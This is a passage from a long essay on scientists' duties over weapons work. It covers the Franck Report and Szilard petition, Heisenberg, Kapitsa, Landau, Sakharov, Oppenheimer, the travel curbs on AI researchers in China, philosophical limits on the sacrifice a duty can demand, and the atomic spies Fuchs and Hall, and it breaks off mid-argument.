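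*Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) points out that Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for arms control, but the Panel changed the question to whether showing it to Japan would end the war. That question is harder to settle than the Panel's one sentence suggests. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have lost nine-tenths of its peak brightness within about eight seconds and left no lasting evidence. But a bomb on forested mountains near Tokyo would have felled and burned trees over an area three kilometres across, and Yoshida and von Hippel think this might possibly have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities. They are less hopeful that a demonstration would have helped arms control, given Stalin's paranoia.

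### What the censors cut

In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, asked the Army to declassify it. Censors demanded eight changes before he could publish it that May. Some concerned thorium, a possible bomb material that Groves was trying to buy up around the world. *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that others had no technical content. The censors removed the claim that the way the world first learned of the bomb might be of fateful importance, and the closing plea to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range policy.

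Censors inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. In that sentence, the Franck Report said that early, unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany" (he is not quite sure of "nascent"). He concludes that the cuts were mostly political, since officials were then arguing over who should control atomic energy. The version Americans could read during that argument in 1946 lacked some of the report's most important sentences.

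### From the first draft of the petition to the last

When the Army suddenly prohibited telephone calls to Los Alamos, Szilard guessed that a test was near. He no longer expected to change the government's mind, but he thought scientists should go on record against bombing cities. Szilard's recollection appears in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir and archive study by Gest, a scientist who signed a version of the petition at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

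On 3 July Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He added that American planes were already doing to Japan what Americans had condemned Germany for doing to England. He asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed the petition, and he rewrote it to win more support.

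The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. It omits the draft's references to the annihilation of cities and its comparison with German raids. It also makes the request conditional, asking that the United States not use the bomb unless it has published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. If both conditions are met, Truman should weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The draft mentioned surrender terms but did not make them part of the request. Szilard also added the argument that America's lead in atomic power obliged it to show restraint, because a country that abused its lead would find it harder to bring the weapon under control later.

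This is a different moral position. If the bombing is wrong because it annihilates a city full of people, it is still wrong after Japan's government refuses to surrender, whereas under the final text such a refusal might make it permissible. Someone who thought the bombing wrong in all circumstances was signing something weaker than her own view. By weakening the text, Szilard got 70 signatures, including his own, from people ranging from an assistant director of the laboratory to a technician. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee signed, Szilard and J. J. Nickson. Gest counted slightly fewer names at Chicago and found about 152 signatures on three versions in the archives, including at least 67 from Oak Ridge.

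In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), sent to colleagues at other sites on 4 July, Szilard compared their position with that of Germans who had kept quiet under the Nazis. Many Americans blamed those Germans and rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though Germans who protested risked their lives or liberty. The scientists risked only the displeasure of the people running the project. Szilard was asking colleagues to apply to themselves the standard they applied to others, without equating the two governments. Anyone who held that standard could not use futility as an excuse for not signing. But the comparison gave colleagues who thought bombing Japan was right no reason to sign.

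### Thirteen days to a filing cabinet

Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Nichols to Groves, and Groves to Stimson's office, where it arrived on 1 August. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put it in the secret file. Truman was still in Europe. Gest says in one place that Stimson was too, but elsewhere that he had returned on 30 July, in which case he could have read the petition. The bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

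Captain Gordon Arneson wrote in a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reprints, that the petition was not forwarded because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But the Panel had reported a month before Szilard finished the petition, and its members disagreed with him. With no other representatives, the scientists who shared his view did not get much of a hearing.

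Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, Szilard told the Army that he meant to publish the petition, which contained no technical secrets. Groves had it reclassified as secret. In a letter to Szilard, an officer guessed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. The government declassified the petition in 1958.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the laboratory in July. Section chiefs showed the options to staff one at a time, and about two-thirds of the academic personnel voted in the sections polled. Daniels (1945) gave these results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

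| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
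| Withhold military use but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found 72% for a demonstration first, a reading that Gest endorses. Both totals include the 69 people in the second row. Since another option offered an "experimental" demonstration, a "military" one presumably meant hitting a real target, but "before full use" implies something less than destroying a city. It is hard to believe that many voters had in mind the reading a defender of the bombing could offer, in which Hiroshima was the demonstration and the three days before Nagasaki were the new chance to surrender.

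Only 15% of respondents chose immediate use on purely military grounds. The poll cannot measure support for the petition, because no option mentioned publishing surrender terms.

### What happened to the signers

Szilard was right that he and his colleagues would not go to prison, but he underestimated Groves. On the day of the cover letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. A leak at that meeting could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" (Groves and Lindemann (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

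The other signers were mostly junior and had no fame to protect them. Few kept working in the weapons industry after the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted to build weapons. Gene Dannen, who published the list of signers, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He infers that officials used these lists to retaliate. His suspicion is reasonable, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

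### The argument that scientists should leave it to the government

Nobody at Los Alamos signed, because Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition there. Teller later said he was ashamed of having given in to Oppenheimer, who had told him that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind and knew too little about it. He sounded less reluctant in early July 1945, when he wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) that having happened to develop the weapon gave scientists no special voice in its use, and that using it in combat might even help to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He added that if Szilard ever persuaded him that the work was wrong, he would quit rather than protest.

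Oppenheimer's view has considerable merit. A physicist can estimate the size of the explosion, but not how Japan's cabinet will react or how many soldiers an invasion will kill. Officials have better information on those questions, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. If experts could veto any policy they disliked, people with rare skills would rule everyone else. The scientists were also safe in Chicago, and some Oak Ridge staff argued in a counter-petition that the men fighting in the Pacific were entitled to any weapon that might end the war sooner.

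The petitioners asked Truman, as commander-in-chief, to make the decision, and did not claim a veto for themselves. Telling the responsible person about a danger respects his authority, and if only a few people know of the danger, the duty to tell him falls on them. The Panel had recommended direct military use and then, in the next paragraph, denied any special competence in political, social and military problems. If lacking that competence was a reason for Szilard to keep quiet, it was equally a reason for Oppenheimer, who sat on the Panel, not to recommend military use.

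The scientists' competence also depended on the question. Franck's committee judged well how soon other countries could build a bomb, which was largely a scientific question, while Groves relied on controlling the ore. None of the physicists, including the four on the Panel, had much expertise in judging whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

The more a government keeps secret, the weaker the argument that scientists should defer to it because it is elected. The public and most of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, so voters could not object. Szilard told his colleagues that this ignorance increased their responsibility, since they were the only citizens able to form an opinion. A democracy can keep a weapon secret in wartime and still hold its leaders to account afterwards. Teller accepted secrecy on roughly those terms, and wanted the government to publish the main facts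 as soon as the military situation allowed. But holding leaders to account cannot reverse a bombing, and officials made it harder to do by suppressing the petition for 13 years. At most, then, scientists owed deference to Truman's decision, but not to Groves's decision about what Truman would read.

The engineer in California hears a similar argument from the Pentagon, which defends all-lawful-use clauses by saying that no company should set the military's rules. She has better grounds for deferring than Szilard had, because the public knows the programme exists and can vote accordingly. She has less reason to defer on terms that officials keep secret even from senators.

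### What staying achieved, and whether to go public

The protests probably could not have stopped the bombing. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the Navy, dissented on the Interim Committee and then made his case to Truman in person. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had thought about a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. If that memory is accurate, another document is unlikely to have changed his mind.

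The objectors also kept working on the project. Gest received a certificate from Stimson, dated the day of the Hiroshima bombing, thanking him for work essential to producing the bomb. By July, resigning would not have delayed the bomb much, because the Chicago scientists had largely finished their part. Staying let them organise and leave a written record. Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear danger founded that September, and Szilard helped lead the campaign that put atomic energy under civilian control.

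Nichols advised Groves to send the petition to the President, with suitable comments, because this would make it easier to control scientists who had political ideas. Szilard later wrote a satirical story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which he offers the petition as his defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to submit it through his own chain of command.

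That is a little unfair to the real Szilard, who could not have known before Hiroshima that the petition was sitting in a file. But the silence after the Franck Report was a warning that the petition might be ignored too. Rabinowitch remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall" because one could write to Washington, or even go there, and never get a reaction.

Did that silence oblige them to tell the newspapers? The case for doing so is serious, since tens of thousands of lives were at stake and nobody else could speak. Against it, publication would have revealed the weapon to Japan in the middle of a war, on the strength of a guess that this would save more lives than it cost. It would also have exposed the scientists to prosecution under the Espionage Act. With the benefit so uncertain and the sacrifice so heavy, it is hard to see a duty to publish before Hiroshima, though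 a scientist who had done so might have had a defence. (The general conditions for whistleblowing belong to the case of Mordechai Vanunu, below.)

After Hiroshima, the case for keeping the petition secret was weaker, because the enemy knew about the bomb and classification now mainly protected the government's reputation. Szilard asked for written reasons for the classification but in the end did not publish the petition. Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson lawfully made the argument without the document. In October, they wrote in *Life* magazine that scientists were morally obliged to warn the public, as well as policy-makers, about nuclear weapons.

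## When refusal is dangerous: Heisenberg, Kapitsa, Sakharov and AI researchers in China

The Chicago petitioners mostly risked their careers, but physicists in Germany and the Soviet Union worked on nuclear fission for governments that imprisoned and killed their critics. It is hard to say how much danger they were obliged to accept to avoid arming those governments, because several of them were in less danger, or were more willing to do the work, than their admirers later supposed.

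### Whether the German physicists stalled

Werner Heisenberg was the best-known physicist in the uranium project that the German army set up in 1939. In June 1942 he and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb. From then on they worked on a small reactor. The journalist Robert Jungk later wrote a book claiming that they had conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. According to *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022), Jungk had interviewed Heisenberg and a close colleague, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Late in life, it reports, Jungk called the book an example of wishful thinking.

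The Allies held ten of the physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* covers the evening they heard about Hiroshima. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because all the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, whose work had led to the discovery of fission, did not believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge called Weizsäcker's claim "absurd" and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Bagge also remembered a meeting in September 1939 at which someone asked whether one ought to do such a thing, and two senior physicists stood up and insisted that it must be done.

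Heisenberg said that evening that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be building an engine and not a bomb. He also said that in 1942 the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Their reluctance may have come from fear of punishment rather than scruple, since Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, all the physicists would have lost their heads. Promising Hitler a bomb was more dangerous than telling him it would take too long, so their caution is weak evidence that they took any risk to obstruct him.

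When the transcripts came out in 1992, people on every side found support in them. Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg had denied Hitler the bomb, while Paul Lawrence Rose put him on the same moral level as the worst Nazis. Physics Today attributes this partly to the incomplete record, since the Allies transcribed only the passages they thought important and reused the disks, and little survives in the original German. Most historians agree with Mark Walker, who found that both officials and scientists expected to win the war quickly, before a bomb could be ready, and that the scientists did not conspire to withhold it.

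Some technical evidence supports a kinder view. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, pointed out that Heisenberg did not know the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that would explode, and had to work it out at Farm Hall. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Bethe took this as proof that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb. But a physicist might skip that calculation because he dreaded the answer or thought Germany could not build a bomb.

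Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, offers the more modest defence that Heisenberg was relieved when the decision of 1942 spared him from choosing between building the bomb and risking his life by refusing. If so, nobody knows what he would have done under orders. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, notes that Walker tempers his judgement of the physicists' compromises by asking who would wish to have been in their place. That is fair, but staying out of the project was sometimes possible. Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate interned with the others, never worked on it.

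### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when Soviet officials stopped him from returning after a visit home in 1934. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his English equipment for it. During the war, his machines supplied liquid oxygen to the air force and to makers of explosives. In August 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police. By the end of November he had twice asked Stalin to release him, complaining that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score.

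Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, remembered Kapitsa as a man who refused military research. In his account, published in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Kapitsa explained that scientists are like artists and want people to talk about their work. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) gives a different reading of Kapitsa's 1945 letters, in which he told Stalin that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to run it his way. He wanted one person in command and a rule that a scientist must sign administrators' orders. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa threatened to resign to gain more authority. Kapitsa had no settled objection to weapons, since he later tried to interest politicians in the military uses of his new research.

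Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee in December 1945. In August 1946 the government dismissed him from his institute and from the oxygen agency he ran, after a commission that included three of his scientific opponents had criticised his machines. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria was probably behind this, but the evidence is circumstantial. Kapitsa continued small experiments at his country house. He lost a university post in 1950, apparently for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday, and got his institute back only in 1955, two years after Beria's arrest.

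Kapitsa was therefore not a martyr to conscience, but his case shows roughly what a famous scientist could lose by defying Beria. He lost his institute for nine years. He kept his life and liberty, and the president of the Academy of Sciences, who had carried out the order to dismiss him, privately asked another institute to hire him. A less famous scientist could not have counted on keeping either or on getting such help.

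### Landau's minimum

Lev Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitsa's institute, had more reason to be afraid. The secret police had held him for a year in the late 1930s and released him partly because Kapitsa pleaded for him. *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (Bukovsky Archive, 2017) translates a secret police report of December 1957 that describes his attitude to the bomb. According to the report, he was determined in 1952 to do as little as possible. He said a reasonable man should keep away from such practical work, but should refuse it very carefully. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science if his passport did not record him as a Jew. He said secret work gave him some influence, and called himself "an educated slave".

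Stalin died in March 1953. By April 1955, Landau was telling an informer that he would never work on secret projects again. When the official in charge of nuclear work summoned him, Landau politely avoided committing himself and agreed only to discuss the subject occasionally. He told the informer that no such discussions would actually take place.

The report relies on informers and hidden microphones, and nobody has verified the translation. Landau may also have played down his contribution to friends who disliked the regime. According to the report's summary, he carried out specific tasks "in good faith". But his conduct fits his stated reason unusually well, because he had said that he worked for protection and he stopped once he needed less of it.

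### Sakharov's belief in parity

Andrei Sakharov turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947, according to the American Institute of Physics history *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. He wanted to stay in fundamental science with his teacher, Igor Tamm, and he suffered no reported punishment for refusing. In 1948 the government recruited Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov went with him. In 1949 Beria personally offered Sakharov a move to the secret weapons laboratory, which was impossible to refuse, according to the website sakharov.space. Even under Stalin, then, a young physicist could sometimes decline if he had a nonpolitical reason and the invitation did not come from too senior an official.

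But by then Sakharov was a willing recruit. The Nation's *A Bombmaker of Conscience* describes him as an eager servant of the state, which he thought represented a breakthrough into the future. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (Sakharov, 1983), he recalled that he and his colleagues were all convinced that their work was vital to "a worldwide military equilibrium". This was the Soviet version of the rival-threat justification. The United States already had the bomb and had used it, and Sakharov thought that neither side would dare to attack if both had it.

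The argument has some force, but it justifies only matching a rival. Sakharov went on to design a bomb of unprecedented power. In *Patriotic Work*, published in the London Review of Books, the biologist Max Perutz asked what need there was for such weapons. He saw no sign that Sakharov ever asked whether it had been wise to arm his rulers, even after he understood what they were like. In 1980, when officials demanded that he return his medals, Sakharov refused because he believed he had earned them.

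From the late 1950s Sakharov campaigned against nuclear tests, and he clashed with Khrushchev over them in 1961. After his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad in 1968, the government barred him from secret work. In January 1980 it banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he lived with a policeman at his door until 1986. He pointed out that friends had received long prison sentences for similar dissent. His fame as a weapons designer probably protected him, which is a reason for staying that Rotblat did not have. But he gained that protection by building the hydrogen bomb, and a person who joins a project in order to criticise it safely later must first contribute a great deal to it.

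### Oppenheimer's lost clearance

Democracies punish scientists too. Robert Oppenheimer, who had refused to let Szilard's petition circulate at Los Alamos, advised the US government in 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether to restore his suspended security clearance. The charges cited his past Communist associations, lies he had told security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before the clearance was due to expire. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

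Oppenheimer lost his security clearance and his influence on policy. He kept his freedom and his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study, so his punishment was much lighter than Sakharov's exile to Gorky. It was still a warning to other government advisers, because he had neither refused an order nor gone to the newspapers. Part of the case against him was that he had given unwelcome advice when officials asked for it.

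### What is known about AI researchers in China

Chinese law gives the state broad claims on its citizens. Article 28 of the 2017 intelligence law allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, with criminal penalties in serious cases. The 2015 National Security Law adds a duty to give necessary assistance to security agencies, the police and relevant military bodies. Neither law explicitly requires an engineer to accept a research post or design a weapon, but the wording gives officials wide discretion over how to treat someone who declines.

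The recent restrictions concern travel. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that by May 2026 leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Employers were also asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

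On 15 September 2026 the government put part of this into formal rules. They permit exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The grounds include breaking technology export rules, and analysts worry about how broad they are, as Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, reports. Two weeks later Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, links the restrictions to official fears of losing technology and talent, which grew after the American company Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus. (Beijing forced Meta to undo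 the deal.)

None of this shows whether a researcher in Hangzhou can turn down military work. The restrictions make it harder to leave the country, but not necessarily to leave a project. She may be able to ask for another team or move to a company with fewer government customers, as engineers elsewhere do. Outsiders do not know how often Chinese AI companies ask their staff to do military work, how many decline, or what happens to them. The lack of known refusals proves little, because someone who refuses carefully leaves no public trace. Historians know about Landau's excuses, for example, because the police were listening to him.

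Chinese researchers may also be willing participants. Some may think, as Sakharov did, that parity will keep the peace, and others may like the work or want their country to succeed. An engineer can resent having to hand in her passport and still believe in the project. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* observes that Beijing treats technical talent as a strategic asset, but that describes the government's attitude, not the researchers'.

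### How much sacrifice a duty can require

Philosophers disagree about when a sacrifice becomes too great for morality to demand. Peter Singer sets the strictest standard. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) he argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in and ruin their clothes, and Singer thought that distance makes no difference, so we owe the same to strangers dying of hunger abroad. For a weapons researcher, this means roughly that she must refuse whenever

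H > C

where H is the harm to others that her refusal would prevent and C is her own loss. Prison is a terrible loss, but it is smaller than the deaths of many people. On the other hand, Singer's principle does not require futile sacrifices, and H is close to zero for an engineer who is easily replaced.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), allowed people to give their own lives extra weight. A person cares about her own projects and family far more than an impartial observer would, and Scheffler thought morality should make room for that. On his view she must refuse only if

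H > M × C

where M is a number greater than one. Nobody knows how large M should be, and Scheffler did not say. He described a permission, so a person may still choose the larger sacrifice. Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, objected that the same permission would let people do harm to protect their own interests. If I may let a stranger die to avoid a heavy loss, the formula seems to say that I may also kill him to avoid it. That objection matters here because a weapons researcher is being asked to contribute to harm, and to repair the formula Scheffler would need a separate rule against doing harm, which his book declined to defend.

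In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues on grounds of fairness that nobody has to sacrifice more for the general good than they would if everyone did their part. This limit suits cases where many people contribute to an outcome. If all the engineers who ought to refuse did so together, their employer could hardly punish them all, and each would lose little. An engineer whose colleagues stay silent would face a much larger penalty for refusing, and on Murphy's view she does not have to accept it. Critics reply that if two people come across two drowning children and one walks on, the other should surely save both.

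### Whether a duty not to harm is stricter

Most people would say that I may let a stranger die if I could save him only by spending five years in prison. Hardly anyone would say that I may kill a stranger because someone threatens me with five years in prison if I refuse. My loss and the number of lives at stake are the same in both cases, so the duty not to harm seems to require a greater sacrifice than the duty to help.

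A researcher's refusal to design a weapon falls mainly under the duty not to harm, while sabotaging the project or warning foreign governments falls mainly under the duty to help. She may therefore have to refuse even when the consequences for her would be severe enough to excuse her from sabotage. If Heisenberg had been ordered to build the bomb, his duty not to build it would have been stronger than his duty to smuggle out a warning.

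But in most weapons work, unlike in killing a stranger, an engineer makes a small contribution that slightly raises the chance that other people will do something wrong. It would be odd to demand that she give up ten years of her life to avoid a tiny part in an unlikely harm, so the duty not to harm must also weaken as the contribution gets smaller or its effect less likely.

### Duress as a justification and as an excuse

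A threat can make it right to give in. If Landau helped with a few calculations that others could have done, and refusing would have sent him to a camp, he may have chosen the lesser evil, and duress would then justify his conduct. In other cases giving in is still wrong, but duress excuses it because the threat is so severe that most decent people would have yielded.

Someone with a justification has nothing to apologise for afterwards, but someone with only an excuse should regret what they did, repair what they can and stop as soon as the danger passes. Landau at least stopped once the danger had passed.

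Courts are reluctant to accept duress as a defence to the gravest crimes, and English law does not allow it for murder. In 1997 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled three to two that duress could not fully excuse Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had shot dozens of unarmed men near Srebrenica under threat of death. He later received a reduced sentence. Where courts do accept duress, they generally require a threat of death or serious injury, so the threat of losing a laboratory would not count, though it can still lessen moral blame.

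### Three engineers who would pay different prices

Three hypothetical engineers play equal parts in building an AI targeting system, and they have good reason to think that using it would be wrong. The figures below are invented, and all are in years of ordinary life.

- One would be without a salary for a few months before finding another job, a loss of about 0.25 years.
- Another works in the United States on a visa tied to her job. If she resigns, she normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave, and leaving would uproot her family. Call that 2 years.
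- The last lives under a government that might imprison her. A 30% chance of ten years in prison comes to 3 years.

Suppose the system is expected to wrongly kill 1,250 people, each of whom loses 40 years of life. The total loss is 50,000 years, or 5 years for each of the 10,000 people who contributed. Dividing the harm equally is crude, but it gives a figure to which the theories can be applied. If an engineer is hard to replace, her refusal prevents the loss of the full 5 years. If her employer has a four-in-five chance of replacing her, it prevents the loss of only 1 year on average.

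| View | Loses a salary (0.25) | Loses a visa (2) | Risks prison (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer: refuse if this prevents more harm than it costs her | Must refuse | Must refuse only if hard to replace | Must refuse only if hard to replace |
| Scheffler: the same, but her own loss counts double | Must refuse | Must refuse only if hard to replace | May stay |
| Murphy: she need not lose more than if everyone refused (here, half a year) | Must refuse | May stay | May stay |
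| Duty not to harm: refuse unless her loss is more than twice her share of the harm | Must refuse | Must refuse | Must refuse |

All four views agree that if the work is wrong, an engineer who would lose only a few months' pay can hardly justify doing it by arguing that refusal is too demanding. Most engineers in the American AI industry are in this position, because skilled people there find new jobs easily.

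The duty not to harm is the strictest view in the table because it applies whether or not someone else would take over, but its results depend on the size of the harm. If the system would wrongly kill 200 people instead of 1,250, each engineer's share falls to 0.8 years and the limit to 1.6 years. The engineers facing prison or the loss of a visa could then stay without doing wrong. Nobody working on a secret system could estimate the deaths closely enough for this arithmetic to settle real cases.

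Murphy's limit fits the duty to help better than the duty not to harm. My neighbours' willingness to poison a well does not entitle me to add a little poison. So the most defensible position combines a strict duty not to contribute to serious wrongs with generous excuses for people who break it under threat of prison. If officials respond to a researcher's refusal by restricting the travel of her husband and children, her family bears part of the sacrifice, and she has less right to impose it on them than to accept it herself.

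### Doing less without openly refusing

Much of what these physicists did fell between obedience and refusal. Sakharov at first said he preferred fundamental science, and Landau did less than he could have and then made polite excuses. An AI researcher could likewise choose to work on medical models, ask for a transfer, or turn down a promotion that would involve secret work. Such choices are far less dangerous than open refusal, so a researcher in danger who thinks the work is wrong has a strong duty to look for them, even if she has no duty to go to prison.

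A scientist as able as Landau could help a weapons project a great deal even by doing the minimum. Quiet slacking also deceives colleagues, and in some jobs it increases the danger. If an engineer tests a targeting model carelessly because she disapproves of it, the military may use the model anyway and kill more people by mistake. She would do better to take on fewer tasks and do them properly.

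A concealed refusal is also hard to prove afterwards, even to oneself. Weizsäcker could later attribute years of modest progress to principle, while Bagge saw the same years as a failure. A researcher who keeps a private note of what she declined and why would have more reliable evidence than her memory, but the note might put her in serious danger under a government that searches homes.

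## Atomic spies and the Pugwash Conferences

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, did their work well and secretly passed it on to the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, who left the laboratory in 1944, later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met openly and lawfully to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. Hall and Rotblat both appealed to something like internationalist loyalty, which puts humanity before any one state. That loyalty is a much better reason for talking to foreign colleagues than for giving one government's secrets to another.

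### What Fuchs and Hall gave away

Fuchs was a German Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, contacted Soviet intelligence the same year, and came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He said in his 1950 confession that he had had complete confidence in Soviet policy. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was not an enemy.

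Hall was 18 when the Manhattan Project recruited him from Harvard. According to The Nation, by the summer of 1944 the German army was in retreat and he had begun to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. Late that year he gave a friend, Saville Sax, a written description of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, and Sax took it to a Soviet agent in New York. Hall passed on more information twice in 1945. These details come from a book by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, summarised in the Associated Press article *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him; the main evidence was in decoded Soviet cables that the government wanted to keep secret.

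In a statement for the book, Hall wrote that in 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression". He was probably thinking of Germany, where a depression had helped bring Hitler to power. But his Soviet contact, Sergei Kurnakov, reported at the time that Hall had said no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a terrible thing. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* reproduces Kurnakov's account.

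These reasons have different implications, because anyone who fears all monopolies should also fear a Soviet one, and trusting only Moscow means taking a side. Kurnakov had an interest in making his recruit sound devoted, and Hall could have come to describe his own motives more favorably over 50 years. According to the Nuclear Museum, Hall also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb after the war, which went far beyond warning an ally that the atomic bomb existed.

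### How much sooner the Soviet Union had a bomb

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying had saved the Soviets one to two years. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that the spying gave them "a leg up", but that producing the material for a bomb was still a formidable task. He had heard that a store of uranium oxide found in Germany alone saved them about a year.

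The journalist David Lindorff goes further in a book about Hall, which ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents. He argues that Hall and Fuchs ended the American nuclear monopoly and so created mutual deterrence. But Holloway estimates that the monopoly, which lasted four years, would have lasted only five or six without espionage. Deterrence was coming anyway, so the spies deserve credit or blame only for what changed because it came a year or two early.

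The Korean War began during that period. The United States fought it without using atomic bombs, perhaps partly because it feared Soviet retaliation. But Stalin approved the North Korean invasion in early 1950, and historians count his new bomb among the possible reasons. Nobody can say with confidence whether the spies saved lives on balance.

On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but concludes that it definitely influenced Truman's decision six weeks later to proceed with an all-out programme. Hall may have hoped that parity would calm the United States, but the discovery of the spying alarmed it.

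### The case against the spies

Fuchs's colleagues talked freely in front of him because they thought he was bound by the same rules, and some of them trusted him with their children. After his arrest, suspicion fell on Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had brought him into the project and given him a home. A spy exposes his friends to much of the risk without their consent, while an honest objector like Rotblat takes most of it himself.

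Hall also gambled with the safety of people who had no say in his decision. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) why this kind of gamble tends to go wrong even when everyone means well. Suppose that disclosing a secret would do harm, and that each of n scientists who know it has a probability q of wrongly concluding that it would do good. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them discloses it is

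1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

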